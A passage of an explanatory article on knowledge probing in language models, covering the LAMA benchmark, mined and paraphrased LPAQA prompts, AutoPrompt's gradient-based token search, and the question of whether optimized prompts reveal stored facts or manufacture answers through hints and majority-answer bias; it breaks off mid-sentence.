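# Whether optimized prompts reveal or create factual knowledge in language models

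## How language models are asked for facts

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict missing or following words. Because text contains facts, a network that predicts it well learns some of them. If a model reliably continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, must hold some information about France. Since 2019, researchers have tried to measure how much factual information the weights hold by giving a model a short text, called a prompt, and checking what it produces. The results depend a good deal on the prompt's wording. This led to prompt search, any automatic procedure that picks or changes a prompt because it scores better on known answers, and then to a dispute over what the higher scores mean. A better prompt may bring out knowledge that a poorly worded one did not, but it may also supply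 part of the answer.

### Filling a blank

Before a model can process a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, the Google model used for most of the early results in this field, has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. It keeps "Jean" as one token but splits the surname "Marais" into "Mara" and "is". The model looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that represents the token inside the network (768 numbers in BERT-base, the smaller version). The network's layers then combine the embeddings of the whole text, and the network assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of appearing at a given position.

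Language models differ in which part of the text they use to predict a token. A left-to-right model, the design behind today's chatbots, predicts each token from the tokens before it. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a masked model of the same name, which uses the context to the left and right at once. During training, a special mask token replaces some of the words, and the network learns to restore them. BERT-base has 110 million parameters and was trained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, 3.3 billion words in total.

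That training makes it easy to ask BERT for a fact. The experimenter writes "Dante was born in ___", puts the mask token in the blank, and takes the token with the highest probability as the answer. The model needs no further training. The blank can also be mid-sentence, as in "Patrick Oboya plays in ___ position", where the last word indicates what sort of answer fits. Computing the probability of a mid-sentence word is impractical with a left-to-right model, so Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) used only masked models in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, as did much of the later work.

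### The LAMA benchmark

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) turned blank-filling into a benchmark called LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis). They wrote each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, place of birth, Florence). For each relation, they hand-wrote one template sentence with a slot for the subject and a blank for the object, and used it for every fact of that relation. They defined a model as knowing a fact if it predicts the object correctly in such a sentence. This definition is practical, but it doesn't address how the model arrived at the word.

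LAMA has several parts, including one on common sense and one made from reading-comprehension questions. Later work on prompts has mostly used the part called T-REx, whose facts come from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. It covers 41 relations with at most 1,000 facts each, 34,039 in all. To score a fact with subject $s$, relation $r$ and object $o$, the experimenter puts $s$ into the template $t_r$ and finds

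$$\hat{o} = \arg\max_{o' \in V} P(o' \mid t_r(s)),$$

the token in the candidate list $V$ that the model considers most probable in the blank. The fact counts as correct if $\hat{o} = o$. Accuracy is the share of correct facts within each relation, averaged over the 41 relations, so a relation with 200 facts weighs as much as one with 1,000.

Every object in LAMA is a single token. Petroni and colleagues chose this because answers of several tokens require extra settings, such as how many candidate sequences to keep and how to penalise length, that would make the measurement less clear. They also had every model choose from the same list of about 21,000 candidate tokens, since the right token is harder to rank first in a longer list.

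The model gets credit only when its first choice exactly matches the benchmark's answer, and some of the failures look more like accidents of wording than ignorance. For "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___", the larger version of BERT gave Rome a very slightly higher probability than Florence, the correct answer. For "English bulldog is a subclass of ___", its first choice was "dogs", but the benchmark's answer was "dog", which the model ranked third.

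With the handwritten templates, BERT-base scored 31.1% on average, and BERT-large, which is about three times the size, scored 32.3%. BERT-base's scores varied widely by type of relation. It scored 68.0% on the two relations that pair one subject with one object (a country with its capital, and the reverse) and 24.7% on relations where a subject can have several right answers, such as which countries share a border.

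Petroni and colleagues also scored a much simpler baseline, which ignores the subject and always gives the majority answer, the object that occurs most often for the relation. It came surprisingly close, at 22.0%. They counted frequencies in the test facts themselves, so no method that gives one fixed answer per relation could score higher. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, took the majority answers from a separate set of facts and got 17.3%. Both scores are this high because the answers in Wikidata are unevenly distributed. The answer is French in about 60% of the native-language examples and Antarctica in 72% of the continent examples.

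Jiang and colleagues recomputed accuracy so that each distinct object counts equally, however many facts share it. The majority baseline then falls to 2.2%, while BERT-base with the same handwritten templates still gets 22.8%. The baseline's higher score under the original measure therefore does not mean that two thirds of BERT's score comes from repeating the most common answer. It does show how much a prompt could raise the benchmark score by biasing the model towards the right common word.

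The BERT scores are dated, but they matter here because so many of the prompt searches used BERT. A 2026 factual test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, works quite differently. The model writes a free-form answer to each of 3,000 questions, and each question is asked once. Under Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the prompt contains plain instructions and no worked examples. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly. In the original design, described by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) in *AA-Omniscience*, the model has no documents or search tools and is told to answer only if confident, and a second model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

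### The lower-bound argument

Petroni and colleagues knew that their templates were not the best possible. They found that other wordings did better for some relations and worse for others, depending on the model. They argued that the benchmark therefore measures a lower bound on what a model knows. They compared it to a conventional database, where a query for "is-working-for" returns nothing if the database stores the relation as "works-for", even though the information is there.

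Jiang and colleagues argue that a model may have learned a fact from sentences quite unlike the prompt. If its training text said "The birth place of Barack Obama is Honolulu, Hawaii", then "Barack Obama was born in ___" may be a poor way to retrieve the fact. A failed prompt therefore does not show that the model lacks the fact. To tighten the lower bound on what a model knows, they searched for better prompts, which they mined from Wikipedia or produced by paraphrasing.

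The reasoning is easier to check when written out. Let $K$ be the set of test facts that the weights hold, and $C(t)$ the set of facts the model gets right with prompt $t$. If every correct answer reflects a fact in the weights, then $C(t) \subseteq K$ for every prompt, and so

$$|C(t)| \le |K| \quad \text{for all } t.$$

Suppose a model holds 400 of 1,000 birthplaces, and one prompt template retrieves 150 of them while a better one retrieves 250. Both scores are too low, but the second is closer to the true number. If prompts can only retrieve facts the model already holds, a search for better prompts can never overestimate the model's knowledge, no matter how long it runs or how odd the prompts are, so the highest score is always the best estimate.

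The argument makes two claims. The first is that a wrong answer does not show ignorance, which is hard to dispute, and the bulldog example is enough to make it plausible. The second, written as $C(t) \subseteq K$, is that a correct answer shows knowledge. This claim depends on the unstated premise that the prompt adds no information about the answer. If the prompt does add some, the same model could score 450 on those birthplaces, and nobody could tell from the score alone.

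The premise is fairly safe for a handwritten template. Somebody who writes "[subject] was born in ___" expresses the relation without adding any information about who was born where. A prompt search, however, needs known answers to tell a good prompt from a bad one. Researchers therefore use one set of facts (the training facts) for the search and a separate set (the test facts) for the score. This separation was meant to protect the premise. It assumes, as Zhong and colleagues point out, that facts about some people cannot help to predict the same kind of fact about others, so that Dante's birthplace, for instance, gives no clue to John Donne's. They showed that this assumption fails by searching for prompts on a network with random weights, which cannot know any fact.

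### Answers that come from names

A correct answer can be weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems, even when no one has searched for a better prompt. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) describes an imaginary quiz contestant who correctly gives French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but then gives Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. The second answer raises doubt about whether the contestant knew the first. BERT-base gave the same two answers, and it answered Albanian for the French-speaking actress Orane Demazis.

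To see how much such guessing helps, Poerner and colleagues deleted the questions whose subject names give too much away. They called what remained LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names". The deletion has two steps:

- The first filter removes a fact if the answer appears inside the subject's name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat". This takes out 12% of all facts, and 81% of those about manufacturers.
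- The second filter applies to relations about people, such as native language, nationality and place of birth. It asks BERT about each part of the name separately, with a sentence such as "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___". If the right answer is among the top three for either the first name or the surname, the fact goes. For native language this removes 58% of the facts.

On T-REx together with a smaller set of facts about births and deaths, BERT-base's score fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first filter and to 20.2% after both. Zhong and colleagues report results for T-REx alone, where BERT-base with handwritten templates fell from 31.1% to 21.8%. With the helpful names removed, it does slightly worse than the majority baseline, which doesn't use the subject and scores 23.8% on the same filtered facts.

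The nine-point fall does not measure how many of BERT's correct answers were guesses. BERT may well have learned from its training text what language Jean Marais spoke, but the filter deletes the question anyway, because a correct answer could come from either knowledge or a guess. The filter also catches only the associations that its two rules look for.

### Reveal and manufacture

A correct answer after a prompt search can thus have more than one origin. A prompt *reveals* a fact if it gets the model to use information about that fact already held in its weights. It *manufactures* an answer if the information that produces the right answer comes from the prompt or from the search that made it. The benchmark scores both as correct. Suppose a new wording makes BERT rank Florence above Rome as Conti's birthplace. The prompt has revealed the fact if the ranking changed because BERT had learned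 that Conti was born in Florence. It has manufactured the answer if the wording merely makes Florence more likely for every Italian composer, because many composers in the training facts came from there.

When a model guesses a fact from a name, neither "reveal" nor "create" describes the prompt's effect very well. The model's weights already associate "Jean" with French, so the prompt did not create that association, but it is not information about Jean Marais. A prompt can also do some of each, for different facts of a relation or even for the same fact. For example, a model may weakly associate a person with the right city but give that answer only when the prompt's wording also favors it. It is therefore useful to ask how much each effect contributed to a gain in accuracy.

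How serious the worry is depends on what the search was for. In some experiments, researchers search for a single-answer prompt, which makes the model give one answer they chose in advance. Such a prompt could simply tell the model to repeat the word "Florence", which would work even if the model's training text never mentioned Dante. Other prompts can force the answer in ways a reader would not notice. There are no separate test facts on which such a prompt would fail, so the natural check is to see whether the same search can make the model answer "Venice" just as easily.

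Most of the work on LAMA instead concerns relation-level prompts, where one prompt serves all the facts of a relation and researchers score it on facts that the search did not use. A few tokens cannot hold the birthplaces of several hundred people, so such a prompt cannot supply each answer the way a single-answer prompt can. It can still pick up what the training facts have in common with the test facts, above all which answers are frequent. For native language, a prompt that makes BERT answer "French" for everybody would be right about 60% of the time on people who never appeared in the search, which is nearly twice BERT-base's average over all relations.

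## Prompts mined from Wikipedia and paraphrased

Jiang and colleagues took candidate prompts from ordinary English and used known answers to find which worked best. They released the prompts as the LM Prompt And Query Archive (LPAQA). The prompts raised BERT-base's accuracy on LAMA from 31.1% to 39.6%. The researchers interpreted the higher accuracy as a tighter lower bound on the model's factual knowledge.

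### Collecting the wordings

To mine prompts for each relation, Jiang and colleagues collected the Wikipedia sentences that contain both the subject and the object of a known fact, assuming that such sentences usually express the relation. The simplest way to turn a sentence into a prompt is to keep the words between the two names. For example, "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" becomes "x was born in y", where x stands for the subject and y for the blank.

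This doesn't work for "The capital of France is Paris", because "capital", the word that expresses the relation, comes before both names. Here they used a parser, a program that links each word to the word it depends on grammatically, and followed the shortest chain of links from subject to object. The chain runs from "France" through "of", "capital" and "is" to "Paris". The prompt is everything from the leftmost word of the chain to the rightmost, with the names replaced by placeholders, which gives "capital of x is y". They dropped prompts that had more than ten words or contained only punctuation and function words, and kept the 40 most frequent for each relation.

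The other source of prompts was back-translation of both the handwritten templates and the best mined prompts. A translation system turned each English prompt into seven German versions and each of these into seven English ones. Jiang and colleagues ranked the results by the probability the system assigned to the round trip, and again kept up to 40. Paraphrasing "x shares a border with y" can produce "x has a common border with y" or "x adjoins y".

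### Choosing and weighting them

The training facts, about 950 per relation, also came from Wikidata. Jiang and colleagues scored every candidate by the share of training facts it got right. Using only the best mined prompt for each relation raised BERT-base's accuracy only slightly, from 31.1% to 31.4%. Their best method for finding a single prompt raised it to 34.1%. BERT-large gained more, from 32.3% to 39.4%.

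Since a model may have read about different facts in different phrasings, they also combined prompts into an ensemble. For subject $s$, relation $r$ and candidate answer $o$, the ensemble's score is

$$S(o \mid s, r) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} w_{r,i} \, \log P(o \mid t_{r,i}(s)), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{T} w_{r,i} = 1,$$

where $t_{r,i}$ is the $i$-th prompt for the relation, $w_{r,i}$ its weight (never negative) and $T$ the number of prompts, up to 40. The answer is the candidate with the highest score. In the plain version the best few prompts share the weight equally. In the optimized version, training sets the weights so as to make the right answers to the training facts as probable as possible.

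When the logarithms of the probabilities are averaged, a single prompt can nearly rule out an answer by giving it a very low probability. Suppose one prompt gives Rome a probability of 50% and another gives it 0.1%, while both give Florence 10%. With an ordinary average, Rome ranks first, at 25% to 10%. With an average of logarithms, Florence ranks first, because Rome's combined probability is only about 2% and Florence's is still 10%.

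BERT-base scored 34.2% with the best three mined prompts weighted equally, 34.7% with the best five, and 38.9% with optimized weights. Adding the handwritten templates raised the score to 39.6%. About half of the total gain therefore came from optimizing the weights, the step that fits the training facts most closely. That step sets only 40 numbers per relation, which is too few to store individual facts but enough to give more weight to prompts that happen to favour common answers.

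### What a change of wording does

One example concerns DirectX, a Microsoft product. With the handwritten prompt "DirectX is developed by ___", BERT's first choice is Intel, at about 35%, and Microsoft gets 11%. With the paraphrase "DirectX is created by ___", Microsoft becomes the first choice, but only because Intel drops to 10%; its own probability is still 11%.

Some of the gains on single relations were very large:

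| Relation | Gain in points | Mined prompt | Handwritten template it replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| religion | 60.0 | x who converted to y | x is affiliated with the y religion |
| subclass of | 22.7 | x is a type of y | x is a subclass of y |
| record label | 17.2 | x recorded for y | x is represented by music label y |
| position held | 7.9 | x is elected y | x has the position of y |

Jiang and colleagues noticed that the gains were largest where the handwritten template was grammatically complicated or used uncommon words. Some of the gain may also come from the form of the answer. "The ___ religion" calls for an adjective such as "Christian", while "converted to ___" calls for a noun such as "Islam", and LAMA accepts only one token as correct. Similarly, "English bulldog is a type of" leads naturally to "dog", the correct answer in LAMA where BERT-large had predicted "dogs". A prompt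 that only fixes the form of an answer does reveal knowledge, but the improvement reflects the strictness of the scoring more than any hidden store of facts.

Other prompts add information about the answer. In the weighted ensemble for religion, "x who converted to y" has a weight of 0.615, followed by "y tirthankara x" with 0.190. A tirthankara is a spiritual teacher in Jainism, so the second prompt points to Jainism even before a subject is filled in. It presumably became a candidate because some of the known facts were about Jain figures. The search therefore added a hint about the answer, though one that helps with only a few subjects.

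Changing a single word can also raise accuracy. Replacing "x plays in y position" with "x plays at y position" added 23.2 points, and replacing "x was created in y" with "x was made in y" added 10.8. Neither "at" nor "made" carries any information about a particular subject. The new words may better match the phrasing of BERT's training text, or they may shift its answers towards common ones, much as an inserted "a" can make it answer "bishop". Accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

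### Counting facts and counting answers

It helps to compare the usual LAMA score, a *micro-averaged* accuracy, with the version in which Jiang and colleagues count every distinct object equally. For one relation, this *macro-averaged* accuracy is

$$A_{\text{macro}} = \frac{1}{|O_r|} \sum_{o \in O_r} \frac{\text{correct facts with object } o}{\text{all facts with object } o},$$

where $O_r$ is the set of distinct objects of relation $r$. In both cases they then averaged over the relations.

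A prompt can raise micro-averaged accuracy while lowering macro-averaged accuracy. Suppose a test set has 100 native-language facts, 60 with the answer French and two for each of 20 other languages. With one prompt, the model gets 30 of the French facts and 20 of the others right, which is 50% on both measures. With a second prompt that biases it towards French, the model gets all 60 French facts right but only 14 of the others. Micro-averaged accuracy rises to 74%, while macro-averaged accuracy falls to 38%.

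For BERT-base, the weighted ensemble raised micro-averaged accuracy from 31.1% to 39.6%, but macro-averaged accuracy only from 22.8% to 26.6%. Jiang and colleagues point out that training fitted the weights to individual facts, so an object with 300 training facts had 300 times the influence of an object with one. Prompts that worked well for common answers ended up with the most weight.

The missing 4.7 points may still reflect real knowledge, because a prompt that brings out what BERT knows about French speakers also gains more on the micro average than on the macro average. Repeating the majority answer can't explain the whole gain, since a prompt that did this for every subject would score only about 2% on the macro average. Jiang and colleagues knew that BERT gives the majority answer too often and tried to correct for it by also scoring how well each candidate answer predicts the subject.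 This raised the micro average only from 38.1% to 38.2% and the macro average from 25.2% to 25.5%.

The gain also appears on LAMA-UHN, which leaves out facts that can be guessed from a name. BERT-base rose from 21.3% to 29.4%, nearly as much as on the full set, so better guessing from names can't explain much of the gain. However, always giving the most common answer still works well on the remaining facts. On another part of LAMA, with just three relations, the gain was much smaller, from 9.8% to 10.4%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that one of the three, date of birth, limited the gain because only one prompt got any of those facts right.

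### Weights learned on another model

If the search had merely found quirks of BERT-base, its results should be of little use on other models. Jiang and colleagues tested this by learning the ensemble weights on one model and using them on another. Besides the two sizes of BERT they used ERNIE, a model about as large as BERT-base that also has separate embeddings for entities such as people and places. These are the micro-averaged scores (%) with mined and handwritten prompts together:

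| Model tested | Handwritten template | Weights learned on the same model | Weights learned on another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 31.1 | 39.6 | 40.1 (BERT-large), 39.5 (ERNIE) |
| BERT-large | 32.3 | 43.9 | 42.2 (BERT-base) |
| ERNIE | 32.1 | 43.8 | 40.5 (BERT-base) |

Most of the gain remains when prompt weights tuned on one model are used with another, and BERT-base does slightly better with BERT-large's weights than with its own. The weights therefore reflect something more general than one network's peculiarities. They may favour prompts that express the relation in good English, which any model trained on similar text would handle well. They could equally favour prompts that suit the distribution of answers in Wikidata, which is the same for every model. For example, if French is a common answer, a prompt that makes "French" a more likely prediction would help all three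 models.

### Crediting a fact if any prompt finds it

Jiang and colleagues also report a much higher "oracle" score for BERT-base, 52.6%, which counts a fact as correct if any prompt for its relation produces the right answer. This method can't be used to answer questions, because choosing the right prompt requires already knowing the answer. They offered the score as the upper limit for combining these prompts, and took the gap between it and 39.6% as room for better ensembles.

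The oracle's 52.6% can't be read as the share of facts that BERT-base knows, because it includes every lucky guess. Lucky guesses hardly affect the score for a single prompt, but they add up over 40. For the same reason, 52.6% isn't a safe lower bound, even though the lower-bound argument would make it the tightest one.

Suppose a model knows nothing about a fact and each prompt has a 5% chance of hitting the right answer. If the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one of 40 is right is

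$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{40} \approx 0.87.$$

The oracle would credit this ignorant model with 87% of the facts, although each single prompt would score 5%.

Testing models on mathematics raises the same problem when a model gets many tries at each question. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) describe a set of probability exercises with only 30 different answers. A small model got each exercise right at least once in 8,192 tries. They propose counting a problem as solved only if a minimum share of tries succeed. On LAMA, that would mean crediting a fact only if, say, at least a fifth of the prompts retrieve it.

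The 87% is too pessimistic for BERT, because its answers to different prompts aren't independent. The prompts all run through the same weights, contain the same subject and express roughly the same relation, so a prompt is likely to fail where the others fail. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves, for repeated answers to one prompt, that the formula for independent tries gives an upper limit that correlated tries never reach. For example, if each try succeeds half the time on a tenth of the questions and never on the rest, the average success rate is still 5%, but 40 tries solve only about 10% of the questions rather than 87%.

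The oracle can also benefit when mined prompts are biased toward different answers. If 40 prompts ignored the subject and each always gave a different one of the 40 most common answers, every prompt would be useless, but the oracle would score 100% on a relation with no more than 40 distinct objects. LAMA relations have 151 distinct objects on average, but a few objects often account for most of the facts. Real prompts are far less extreme, but any variety in their biases raises the oracle's score.

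The 52.6% therefore needs to be compared with a baseline that gets as many guesses per fact. The majority baseline's 22.0% comes from only one. One could take BERT's 40 answers for Dante, score them against the birthplace of someone else in the same relation, and do this for every subject. This would preserve the answers' biases and their tendency to agree, and remove only the link to the right subject. The oracle's margin over this baseline would be better evidence of knowledge. Jiang and colleagues give no baseline of this kind.

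Jiang and colleagues also tried to improve the prompts by masking one token at a time and replacing it with the token to which BERT assigned the highest probability, given the known subjects and objects. (They had also tried a gradient-based search, but found it unstable and the resulting English often unnatural.) The oracle score rose from 47.9% to 50.8%, but the score for the best single prompts fell from 31.9% to 30.2%, and the weighted ensemble's from 38.1% to 37.5%. They concluded that the method can find better prompts but that some had overfitted to the training facts. The result is a reason for caution, because prompts that are individually worse but more varied would produce the same pattern.

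### Answers that change between paraphrases

If BERT has stored a fact firmly, it should give the same answer to "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___". Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested this with ParaRel, a set of 328 prompts for 38 LAMA relations. They started from the handwritten templates and added the LPAQA prompts that were correct paraphrases. They drew more from Wikipedia and their own knowledge of English. They measured consistency on the 31 relations where a subject has only one right answer. To make the task easier, they let the model choose only among the objects that occur for the relation, which makes the accuracies higher than the usual LAMA scores.

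BERT-base gave the same answer to two paraphrases of a prompt 58.5% of the time, and BERT-large did so 61.1% of the time. For the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw, BERT-large correctly completed "was born in" with Amsterdam, but it completed "is native to" with Madagascar and "is a ___-born person" with Luxembourg. Consistency varied by relation, from 92% for capitals to 44% for owners.

With the handwritten template, BERT-base got 45.8% of the facts right. It got 63.0% right with at least one paraphrase, but only 27.0% with all of them. Elazar and colleagues treat the 63.0% as the degree to which the model "has" the knowledge. The objection to the oracle therefore applies here too, though less strongly, because there are fewer than nine prompts per relation on average and people checked them all. The 27.0% is not a clean measure either, because always giving the most common answer is perfectly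 consistent and scores 23.1%.

Another experiment gives some support to the idea that BERT holds facts it doesn't reliably produce. Elazar and colleagues trained BERT-base a little further on three relations, rewarding it for giving the same answers to paraphrases. On 25 other relations, the share of facts it got right with every paraphrase rose from 27.3% to 33.2%. The extra training contained no facts from those relations, so it can't have taught them directly. More than half of the improvement appeared even without the reward for consistency, which suggests that much of it came from practice with this style of sentence.

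### Paraphrase tests on newer models

Recent models write free answers instead of filling in a token. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to reword questions from four benchmarks and tested 13 models on them. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of questions correctly in the original wording and 25.0% correctly in every wording. The paper also returns to the oracle measure, counting a question as "latent knowledge" if a model gets it right in at least one wording, on the grounds that a free answer, such as one city out of thousands, is very unlikely to be right by chance.

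The rewordings didn't come from a search that used known answers, which removes one worry about LPAQA. The argument about chance is weaker than it looks, though, because a model that lacks a fact still outputs a plausible answer, not a random one from thousands. There may be few plausible options when the answer is a country or a year.

To try to recover the latent knowledge, they told each model to reword the question before answering, and the results show both possibilities. GPT-4.1 went from 39.4% to 41.8% correct on a subset of SimpleQA with almost no additional wrong answers, which looks like recovered knowledge. The older GPT-3.5 rose from 9.2% to 12.3% correct, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it mostly stopped declining to answer. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from about 19% to 15%.

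Researchers disagree about how unstable current models are across prompts. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring, which rejects right answers in an unexpected form. On one science test, the standard deviation of a model's accuracy over 12 prompts fell from 28 points to half a point when another language model judged the answers by meaning. LAMA's scoring is extremely rigid, so rigid scoring may also explain some of LPAQA's gains.

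When people graded GPT-4.1-mini's answers to 50 SimpleQA questions, 88% of the questions had the same result under all 12 prompts. That figure includes questions answered wrong every time, and the model gets most SimpleQA questions wrong. The 12 prompts also varied only the instructions around each question, not its wording. In Faghih and colleagues' data, 44% of the questions the model got right in the original wording had mixed results across the paraphrases.

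Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test than a single right answer in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They gave models the text of a Wikipedia article up to the point where a fact's object appears, sampled eight answers, and counted the fact as encoded only if more than half of the gradable answers were right. If all eight are gradable, a model with an independent 5% chance of being right on each try would pass for about one in 65,000 facts. A model could still pass by making the same lucky guess every time, so they also excluded facts that the preceding text makes easy to guess.

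By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encode 95–98% of the 2,150 facts in the test. Without step-by-step reasoning, they fail on 26–34% of them when asked direct and reversed questions in two phrasings each. So even with strong models, a wrong answer often doesn't mean that the model lacks the fact, as Jiang and colleagues had argued for BERT. Wording seems to be a small part of the reason. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between the two phrasings in 104 statistical comparisons, though these covered whole sets of questions, and answers to single questions can change in both directions while the average stays the same. The models had far more trouble with rare facts and reversed questions. Gemini 3 Pro could recall 85% of the encoded facts from popular articles and 63% of those from rarely visited ones.

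## Prompts built token by token with gradients

All of LPAQA's prompts began as ordinary English, and Jiang and colleagues had found a gradient-based search unstable. *AUTOPROMPT* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) made such a search work. Its algorithm builds a prompt for each relation from single vocabulary tokens, and the result need not read as language. These prompts raised BERT-base's accuracy on LAMA to 43.3%, which Shin and colleagues took as proof that BERT holds more facts than earlier prompts had shown.

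Shin and colleagues preferred prompts to the usual alternative, a probing classifier, which is a small extra network trained to predict a fact from the model's internal numbers. The classifier has its own weights, so it may learn the answers itself, in which case a high score proves little about the model. A prompt adds no weights, so they treated its score as a lower bound on what the model knows. But AutoPrompt also uses known answers to choose its tokens, so it carries the same risk, though a smaller one.

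### How the search works

For every relation, the prompt consists of the subject, five or seven "trigger" tokens and the blank. At the start each trigger is a copy of the mask token, so the prompt contains no information about the relation. The search then replaces triggers one at a time:

1. It takes a batch of training facts and estimates, for one trigger position, how much each vocabulary token would raise the probability of the right answers.
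2. It collects the $k$ tokens with the largest estimated gain.
3. It puts each of these into the prompt and measures the right answers' actual probability on a second batch of facts.
4. It keeps the best token and starts again.

The estimate in the first step comes from the gradient, which lists how fast the log-probability of the right answer changes as each number in the trigger's embedding changes. If the trigger now has embedding $\mathbf{e}$ and a possible replacement $w$ has embedding $\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}$, the swap changes the log-probability by approximately

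$$(\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}} - \mathbf{e})^{T}\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x_{\text{prompt}}),$$

where $y$ is the right answer and $x_{\text{prompt}}$ the whole prompt with the subject filled in. The part that involves $\mathbf{e}$ is the same for every replacement, so the ranking can ignore it. The candidate set is therefore

$$\mathcal{V}_{\text{cand}} = \underset{w \in \mathcal{V}}{\text{top-}k} \left[ \mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}^{T}\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x_{\text{prompt}}) \right].$$

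Testing every token at a position directly would require running BERT about 30,000 times on each batch. Computing the gradient requires one forward pass and one backward pass, and the tests in the third step need only $k$ more runs.

Suppose embeddings had two numbers instead of 768, the relation is the instrument a musician plays, and the last trigger is still the mask token. Suppose also that the gradient over a batch of musicians is $(2, -1)$. The token "alto", with embedding $(0.9, -0.2)$, scores $2 \times 0.9 + 0.2 = 2.0$. "Electric", at $(0.8, -0.1)$, scores 1.7, and "river", at $(-0.3, 0.5)$, scores −1.1. With $k = 2$, only "alto" and "electric" are tested in the prompt. The right instruments have an average probability of 5% with the mask token, 8% with "alto" and 11% with "electric", so "electric" replaces the mask token. It scored lower than "alto" because a gradient is accurate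 only for tiny changes, and replacing a token is a large change.

### What went into the prompts

Shin and colleagues collected up to 1,000 facts for each relation from T-REx, the larger collection behind LAMA's test facts, and from Wikidata where T-REx had too few. They excluded every fact in the test set, then used 80% of the rest to search for prompts and 20% to pick the best prompt the search found. They also barred proper nouns and any token that was an answer in the training facts from appearing in the prompt, because they feared AutoPrompt could otherwise score well just by putting common answers there.

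Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, found evidence for this concern when they ran the algorithm on OPT-1.3b, a left-to-right model from Meta. One of their prompts for the relation between a place and its continent was "x Antarctica = sequelsStationrough y", which contains the relation's most common answer, Antarctica.

The filter would have blocked that prompt, but it does not block words that only suggest an answer. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues, 2023) lists a prompt for religion that AutoPrompt found with two models working together: "x dynasty mosques helped peacefully spread y". This prompt suggests "Islam" without containing the word. The filter also let through proper nouns such as "Trump" and "Liverpool", which appear in two of the prompts that Shin and colleagues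 found for RoBERTa, a later masked model.

### The scores

These are BERT-base's accuracies (%) on LAMA's test facts and on a second test set, which Shin and colleagues drew from the same collection as the training facts:

| Prompt | LAMA test facts | Test facts from the training collection |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 31.10 | 26.38 |
| Best mined or paraphrased | 34.10 | 31.16 |
| AutoPrompt, five tokens | 42.94 | 45.40 |
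| AutoPrompt, seven tokens | 43.34 | 45.57 |

With a single prompt per relation, AutoPrompt also beat LPAQA's weighted ensemble by about four points. Shin and colleagues concluded that "BERT contains more factual knowledge than previously estimated". But they acknowledged that with unbalanced training data, "the prompts often just increase the likelihood of the majority label".

Results on the second test set give some reason to take this admission seriously. The handwritten templates scored almost five points lower there than on LAMA, while AutoPrompt scored two points higher. The search had probably learned something about the collection, such as its most frequent answers, as well as about the relations. It may also have found wordings that suit the kinds of subject in the collection, which would be less troubling.

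The gains varied enormously from one relation to another. In this selection of prompts for BERT, the accuracies cover only facts whose answer is a single token for both BERT and RoBERTa:

| Relation | Handwritten template | Accuracy (%) | AutoPrompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| genre | x plays y music | 0.7 | x freaking genre orchestra fiction acid y | 60.0 |
| citizenship | x is y citizen | 0.0 | x m³ badminton pieces internationally representing y | 46.1 |
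| instrument | x plays y | 18.9 | x playingdrum concertoative electric y | 42.7 |
| native language | The native language of x is y | 74.5 | xPA communerug speaks proper y | 84.9 |
| place of death | x died in y | 32.1 | x reorganizationotype photographic studio in y | 33.5 |
| capital of | x is the capital of y | 81.1 | x boasts native territory traditionally called y | 63.3 |

The gain for citizenship may come from the form of the answer, as with LPAQA's religion prompt. The quoted phrase "is ___ citizen" calls for an adjective, while "representing ___" calls for a country name, the form used in LAMA's answers. Other tokens look more like hints, such as "electric", which leads naturally to "guitar".

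The search achieved little where the handwritten template was already clear and the answers vary a great deal. On the full test set, accuracy fell from 21.1% to 19.9% for places of birth and from 62.2% to 60.6% for capitals. Both accounts of AutoPrompt predict this. If the search reveals knowledge by improving the wording, it cannot help much where the wording was already good, and if it manufactures answers by favouring common ones, it cannot help where no answer is very common. The results for continents distinguish the two accounts a little better, because accuracy rose from 25.4% to 70.4%, about what a model would score by answering "Antarctica" every time.

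The comparison with RoBERTa is another reason not to read the scores as amounts of knowledge. Shin and colleagues used the large version, which has three times as many parameters as BERT-base and was trained on ten times as much text. With AutoPrompt, it scored 40.0% on the facts that both models could be tested on, while BERT-base scored 45.2%. Shin and colleagues argued that a score is only a lower bound on what a model knows, so RoBERTa's lower score does not mean that it knows less. That is fair, but it also means that the difference between two models' scores is little evidence of which one knows more.

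### Why the prompts are unreadable

The search cares only about the answer's probability. For an answer $a$ and a prompt $q$, it raises $\log P(a \mid q)$, and nothing counts against a $q$ that nobody would ever write. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, propose searching instead for a high value of

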